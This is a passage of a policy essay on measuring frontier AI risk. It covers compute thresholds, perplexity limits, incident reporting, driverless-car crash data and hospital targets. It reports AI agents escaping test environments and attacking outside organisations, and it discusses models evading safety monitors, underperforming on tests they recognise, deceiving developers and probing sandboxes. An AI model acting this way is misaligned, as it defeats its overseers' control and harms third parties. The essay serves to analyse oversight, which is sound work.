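The thresholds are based on the assumptions that more computation makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. But better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. In December 2024, five months after releasing Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama 3.3 and described the two models' performance as similar. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a sixth of the figure for Llama 3.1 and below the EU threshold.

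Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU threshold.

California's threshold already misses leading models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. The figure includes later stages of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One commenter replies that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10²⁶.

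McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites a lawsuit about that incident by California's attorney general, who alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for over two days.

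A developer could also deliberately stay just below a threshold, as Nvidia did when it modified its chips to fit the export rules. McCandlish's disclosure isn't evidence of that. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors. Across the industry, a cluster of models just under 10²⁶ would be a sign of deliberate avoidance, but most developers keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders are unlikely to spot one.

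Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is an easier way to get round the threshold. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters might write two trillion tokens of training text for a model with 70 billion. Writing the text takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations (about two per parameter for each token), and training the smaller model takes 8.4 × 10²³. Under a recital to the AI Act, the computation for producing synthetic data counts towards the EU threshold, but the total here is only about a quarter of that threshold. The smaller model may have picked up many of the larger one's abilities.

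Developers can also use computation after training, which does not count towards a training threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier laws largely assume progress comes from bigger pretraining runs, even as developers were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it makes 100 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it uses 10,000 times as many operations and may solve problems it otherwise wouldn't.

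Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, counts toward the model's total training computation but may add little to it. If it makes up 1% of the total, the developer can do a hundred times as much reinforcement learning and only about double the total.

Because the thresholds apply to each model separately, a developer could also stay below them by splitting a system into several models. For example, it could train three specialist models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each and sell them as one service. Training would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but none of the models would reach the EU threshold.

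### Perplexity as a shared limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what training achieves. The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then for a text of *n* tokens:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

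perplexity = e^loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how to calculate loss and perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model assigns 20% probability to "really" after "I", then 40% to "like" and 10% to "chocolate". The loss is (1.61 + 0.92 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.61 and the perplexity is 5, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

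OpenAI measures its models on its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief reports a loss of about 0.99 (perplexity 2.7) for GPT-3.5. It says that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (perplexity 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

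The essay calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One milestone might be a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company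 that broke the rules.

One clear advantage of perplexity over computation is that it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The commenter was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computation alone, because so much of the progress seems to come from efficiency gains.

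The published figures also revealed a change that a count of operations might have hidden. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit or build better monitoring tools.

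### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

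For the first argument, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
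| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, even though Anthropic calculated the scores itself. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The evidence is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which also mentions other measurements. The examples are also fairly old. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but then improved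 greatly by GPT-6.2. Perplexity would have missed most of the progress in the first period and much less in the second, and a regulator can't know in advance which kind of period will come next.

Two critics of OpenAI's plan disagreed about Kaplan's second argument, that loss is easy to game. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

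The arithmetic supports Stein-Perlman. If a developer adjusts a model so that it gives every correct token 5% less probability than before, the loss rises by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. A model at 0.68 would then measure 0.73 and appear to fall outside Pachocki's window. The model's top choice of token would usually stay the same, and the developer could reverse the adjustment after the test. OpenAI's years of experience with the measure are weak evidence about this danger, because until now the company has had every reason to want an accurate reading.

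Even honest developers would report losses per token that can't be compared across models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models assign a passage the same probability, so that each has a total loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80.

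Dividing by the number of characters would fix that, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that such adjustments are not hard. But each company also tests on its own private code, which may be more or less predictable than another company's. An outside body could solve this by running every company's pretrained models on the same fresh, secret set of texts. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks, while Kaplan proposes independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

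The third argument is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same kind of shift towards whatever a rule leaves out. The o1 and o3 scores show how much developers can gain from reinforcement learning, although they were already moving in that direction without any limit. It is less certain that the result would be more dangerous, because a limit on pretraining might still slow progress overall if reinforcement learning achieves less with a weaker starting model.

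In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Stein-Perlman similarly argued that algorithmic progress would keep accumulating during the pause, so capabilities could jump when it ended.

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more than perplexity, but they are not obviously harder to game. A developer close to a limit would want a low capability score, and a model that recognises the test might underperform without being instructed to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities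 relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Estimating AI's role in research also depends on judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, and the company plans to have independent evaluators working inside it monitor such figures. But someone still has to decide how to classify work that a person and an AI do together, and a company close to a limit would have a strong interest in that decision.

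### Extra criteria, designation and revision

Adding criteria to a trigger can widen it if a model has to meet only one of them, or narrow it if a model has to meet them all. In Kaplan's data, a rule that covered any model with a loss below 0.89 *or* a capability score above 140 would have covered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. A developer would have to manipulate both figures to avoid it. A rule that required both conditions would have covered none of the three.

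California's additional duties apply only to developers with both a model above the compute threshold and revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms but also exempts any that have a dangerous model. A new California bill, SB 27, replaces the revenue test with a spending test. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. This description comes from *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

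Spending doesn't fall just because a company finds a better algorithm, so this part of the test should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. But the company decides which costs to label as frontier research, much as it could have relabelled research hours under the EU's abandoned KPIs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem when they propose limiting the computation that companies use to make AI more capable. They would count doubtful work towards the limit and accept the false positives. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every use of their chips. They don't think the basic version could withstand evasion by companies, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

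The EU's main safeguard is the Commission's power, under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, to designate individual models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

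Designation could catch a distilled model, or an efficient one like Llama 3.3, that a fixed threshold misses. It also discourages developers from training models just below the threshold, because doing so no longer guarantees that they avoid the duties. But the Commission first has to learn what a model can do, and providers do not have to notify anyone when they train one below the threshold. Companies also find it harder to plan around an official's judgement than around a number, and they can challenge a designation in court.

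Legislators can also revise the threshold, but they must first decide whether to raise or lower it. Anthropic wants American law to use 10²⁵ operations because smaller training runs now produce highly capable models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to that figure, which appears in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that the threshold will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, which fits poorly with McCandlish's disclosure.

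Both sides have a point, because they want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced companies has to rise as computation gets cheaper and more firms can afford it. At $2 an hour per chip, the seven million hours in the earlier example would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. Combining a low compute threshold with a revenue or spending test would meet much of Sacks's objection but would leave out small developers.

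How quickly a threshold can be revised also matters. The Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. If the computation needed for a given ability did fall by two thirds a year, then after a two-year delay developers could reach that ability with a ninth of the computation the legislature had in mind.

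## Counting accidents, incidents and near misses

Process percentages, test scores and compute figures are proxies for what regulators care about most, whether people come to harm. Counting harms measures this directly. A developer can't reduce the number of people its product injures by relabelling staff hours or deleting weak tests, and it is free to use whatever safety methods work best. But the worst harms are so rare that safe and dangerous systems alike can go years without causing one, and an official count includes only events that somebody notices and reports.

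### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of causing some harm in every trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or a year of use, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

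The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* ≈ 3 and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, an inspector who sees 1,000 trials without harm can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 3 in 1,000. The record can't support a stronger claim, even if the true rate is one in a billion.

RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their study, gives the benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single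 death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Some of Kalra and Paddock's comparisons required hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo, the driverless taxi company, shows how hard it is to meet this condition. It had driven over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and Waymo gives a figure of 271.3 million for the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the next 275 million will take around 16 months. Waymo will have updated its software long before then, and if each update restarts the count, no version will reach 275 million miles.

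The numbers are worse for catastrophes from general-purpose AI. To show that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per year, a regulator would need a record of 3,000 model-years (each being one model in use for one year) without a catastrophe, because 3/*n* equals 1/1,000 when *n* is 3,000. With 30 frontier models in use at any time, that would take a century. Ten model-years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%.

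Even these figures are optimistic, because model-years are not independent trials. Many models share training methods and safeguards, so one flaw could affect all of them. Models also gain new abilities, and a clean record from models that could not break into a power grid is weak evidence that a model with that ability is safe.

As with tests, a bad record is much more informative than a clean one. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe within the first ten model-years would be about 1%, so a single catastrophe in that time would be strong evidence that the claim was false. Regulators need evidence before a catastrophe happens, so they have to count more common, less serious events. Within AI, they have the most practice doing this with driverless cars.

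### Counting takeovers

Companies testing driverless cars in California used to file annual disengagement reports, which recorded how often the car left autonomous mode, usually because a safety driver took over. Journalists often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Critics, including some of the companies, objected that the figure rewarded the wrong things. In a hypothetical example, one company tests on wide suburban roads and records 10 takeovers in 100,000 miles, while another tests in a crowded city centre and records 100 in the same distance. The first looks ten times better, although its cars may be less capable. The second can improve its figure by moving to the suburbs, where its engineers will learn less. It can also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which is more dangerous because early takeovers prevent crashes during testing.

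California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports in rules adopted in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* cites "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations". During testing, a company must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* says that under a draft of the rules, companies testing without a driver would report such failures monthly and those with a deployment permit quarterly.

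This removes the penalty for cautious takeovers by the driver, which no longer add to the count. But the company now has to judge whether a failure occurred. If a car misreads a scene while its sensors and software run as designed, an engineer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old count included many irrelevant events but left companies less room for interpretation.

The new rules also require data that companies are less able to influence. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists collisions and immobilised vehicles among the events that companies must report. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

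### Counting crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if its automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The original order covered almost any physical contact, however slight.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed updates and some crashes required reports from two firms. The researchers removed incidents on private property, those with the automation switched off, and those that were not really crashes. After reading the descriptions of the remaining 736, they thought it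 likely or possible that a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police in only 22% of cases.

In June 2025, NHTSA's third amendment to the order set minimum levels of property damage for reporting crashes, closer to those that apply to human drivers. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it can make the number of reports fall sharply even if the cars are no safer. Anyone comparing the totals for 2024 and 2026 could mistake the effect of the new threshold for an improvement in safety.

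The order still doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Ten crashes would be alarming over one million miles but excellent over 100 million, and only Waymo publishes the figures researchers need to tell the difference. Companies also redact their crash descriptions, sometimes completely. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, who thinks the results are good but the data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

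### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo counted about 0.67 such crashes per million miles and estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. Waymo counts every crash that injures anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

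Waymo bases its figure for human drivers on crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, excluding those on freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the count of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report.

That last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Crashes in which an airbag opens are also 82% less frequent for Waymo, and Waymo makes no adjustment for unreported crashes in that comparison.

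Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. With 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%, narrow enough to be useful. There were only three crashes involving cyclists, so for those the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times higher than that of human drivers.

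The choice of benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. In San Francisco, the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and types of crash, and they use different human drivers for comparison. The IIHS benchmark includes the surrounding urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the busy districts it serves. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator who let the company choose could expect it to pick the more flattering one.

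A regulator who ignored the benchmark and set a limit on the raw crash rate would recreate the problem with disengagements. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where it operates and 1.95 in Phoenix. If the limit were two, average human drivers would meet it in Phoenix but have more than three times the limit in San Francisco, so a company with mediocre software would have a reason to avoid difficult cities.

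Critics of Waymo's comparison mostly accept the numbers but question what people infer from them. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles may describe a different product. Waymo answers that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles dominate the total. Quartz reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues note that 31 of the 64 cars in their sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. They also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average without being safe.

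The evidence on injuries is strong despite these objections, since independent researchers also found a large reduction. Waymo says that it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths. At the average rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles.

### A hazard the crash rate did not show

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US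 freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Its published comparison couldn't have revealed the problem either, because it leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. The 82% figure is compatible with the DMV's warning, since Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still be dangerous around road workers on a freeway.

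The absence of collisions was not reassuring because, by the rule of three, if Waymo's cars had entered 30 construction closures without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision per entry could still have been almost 10%. The DMV acted without waiting for more data. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and when the cars kept entering construction zones, the DMV took this as evidence that the fix had failed. Waymo can return to California's freeways when it shows that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

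### What developers of general-purpose AI must report

Car crash rates can be calculated from police reports and miles driven, but general-purpose AI has no equivalent of either. People use the same model to write poems and run software, so regulators have no obvious unit to divide the number of incidents by. They have started with the simpler step of requiring developers to report the most serious incidents.

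| Rules | Events that count | Time limit for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Critical safety incidents, including deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
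| New York | Safety incidents, with definitions similar to California's | 72 hours |

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Because these periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement, a developer that investigates slowly gets more time to report. The Code limits this by covering incidents in which the developer reasonably suspects a link.

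In all three places, the developer is the first to decide whether an event counts, and the definitions leave it a lot of discretion. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and steals data from another company, the developer doesn't have to report it under that part of the definition. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could reasonably disagree about. California also lets members of the public report incidents, though few of them can see what happens on a developer's computers.

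The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) warns that the information needed to report an incident accurately is often scattered, and that it may already be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident. Under the Code, developers should therefore keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, and should also take near misses into account. A near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable should prompt a developer to reassess its safety framework.

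### Safety, poor detection or silence

The number of incidents that a regulator hears about is the product of three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year, detects nine and reports eight. A careless one has 40, detects 12 because it hardly monitors its models, and reports six. If a regulator ranks developers by how few incidents they report, the careless one ranks higher despite having four times as many incidents. It also has a reason not to buy better monitoring software, because reporting the extra incidents it detected would lower its rank.

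Underreporting is less of a problem with driverless cars because other people see their crashes. There may be an injured person, a damaged vehicle and a police report, so a company that hides a crash is likely to get caught. IIHS thinks that companies report more reliably than ordinary drivers because breaking the rules would be bad for business. Even so, in 2023 a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company over its failure to report the crash fully. By contrast, if an AI agent gets around its developer's controls and leaves no trace, there may be no witnesses.

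The European Commission has been dealing with these uncertainties since the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

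According to Uuk, the Commission later also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. The first question shows how much a regulator depends on the firms it supervises, even for a basic count. The count also depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's three victims could count as one incident or three, and an attack by hundreds of agents on one platform could count as one incident or hundreds. Road safety researchers have had to settle the same kind of question. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look far worse than it is.

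Uuk adds that the Commission wants to know more about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. If they are, a smaller share of incidents will be detected, and the number of known incidents could fall even as the actual number rises.

These events may not fall under the AI Act. The Act exempts research, and the incidents occurred during testing, so lawyers have questioned the Commission's authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports the contrary view that they could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer could have a dozen such escapes a year and truthfully report no serious incidents under the Act. OpenAI seems to have erred on the side of disclosure. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article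 from a training company, says the Act may not have required OpenAI's report.

By early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, and these can lead to fines. Punishment may be right if the companies took too few precautions. But other developers will notice whether the firms that disclosed their incidents fared worse than those that kept quiet.

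### Protected reporting

American aviation has tried both punishing and protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

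The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, the FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

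The Commission is now in the same position as the FAA in 1975, because it receives the reports and can fine the companies that send them. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but it doesn't stop officials from using what they learn. A body without enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses from AI developers and their staff, remove the names and warn the rest of the industry. For example, if one developer found that its agents could escape through a common configuration error, the others could check for it the same day.

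Immunity for those who report their own mistakes suits individual pilots better than companies. A pilot gains nothing from flying too low and risks a crash. An AI developer may save months by skipping a precaution, so if reporting guaranteed immunity, it could skip the precaution deliberately and then report the result. The aviation system addresses this by denying immunity for deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect developers who report honest errors and near misses, and penalise concealing an error more heavily than making one.

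Under a system like this, an increase in near-miss reports can be good news. Suppose a developer has 1,000 near misses in one year and its staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year, it protects staff who report and fixes some of the causes. Near misses fall to 800, but staff report 40% of them, or 320. The company is safer, and its engineers have more than three times as many cases to learn from.

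The same increase could also mean that safety is getting worse. NASA warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. To tell the two explanations apart, a regulator needs a second source of data that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as automatic logs of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. If reports triple while the number of logged attempts stays flat, staff are probably just reporting more.

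The near misses also have to resemble the disaster the regulator fears. BP's Texas City refinery had few minor injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The injury count was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because slips and falls have different causes. For AI, five reports of agents probing the edges of their sandboxes might help a regulator judge the risk of a model escaping its developer's control far more than a thousand reports of rude chatbot answers, which would be almost irrelevant to that risk.

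A target for the number of near-miss reports would make the reports unreliable. Managers would discourage staff from reporting in order to stay under a maximum, and staff would file trivial reports to meet a minimum. A regulator can instead set targets for the company's response, such as how quickly it investigates a report and whether the same fault recurs after a fix. The DMV judged Waymo's cars in the construction zones this way.

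## What indicators did in hospitals, cars, refineries and reactors

AI regulators have used indicators too briefly for anyone to measure their effect on safety. Other industries have used them for decades, and English hospitals allow a rare comparison with neighbouring countries that did not attach the same consequences to their targets. The cases of Volkswagen, BP's Texas City refinery and the Davis-Besse reactor are individual failures, so they can show how an indicator misleads people but not how often this happens.

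### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the government in England promised to cut the longest waits for planned hospital treatment from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, with a stricter limit each year. From 2001 it also gave each hospital a rating of zero to three stars, based mainly on waiting times. Newspapers published the ratings, and managers of low-rated hospitals could lose their jobs under the policy, which became known as "targets and terror". *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that six of the 12 chief executives whose hospitals received no stars in the first year lost their jobs.

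Scotland and Wales followed much the same health policy as England until 1999, when the UK government handed responsibility for health to new national administrations. Scotland kept a target for waiting times, while Wales dropped its targets and then introduced new ones from 2001. Neither country backed its targets with sanctions comparable to England's. In Wales, people in the health service believed that a hospital that missed its targets would get extra money.

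Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the policy. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

For example, if the share of patients waiting more than six months had fallen by four percentage points in England and risen by two in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of six points. This comparison removes anything that affected both countries equally. Propper and colleagues found that the policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20%, more than nine months by 35%, and more than a year by 60%.

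Scotland's weak targets did not guarantee accurate figures either. Its published statistics left out some patients, including those who had turned down an appointment and those whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 just under 109,000 people were waiting, but the published total covered fewer than 79,000. The published figures also wrongly showed that almost nobody in Scotland waited more than a year. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with the missing patients included, and again with hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge performance. The policy reduced long waits in all three analyses.

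Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, compared England with Wales, where health spending had grown at a similar rate. They estimated that England's nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting nine to 12 months by 67%. They also found some evidence that English hospitals at first reshuffled patients to meet specific targets, which increased the average wait.

Neither comparison can separate the effect of the targets from that of the threat of dismissal, because England introduced them together. But Scotland also had targets, as did Wales from 2001, so the results suggest that targets achieve little when missing them has few consequences.

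### Care outside the targets

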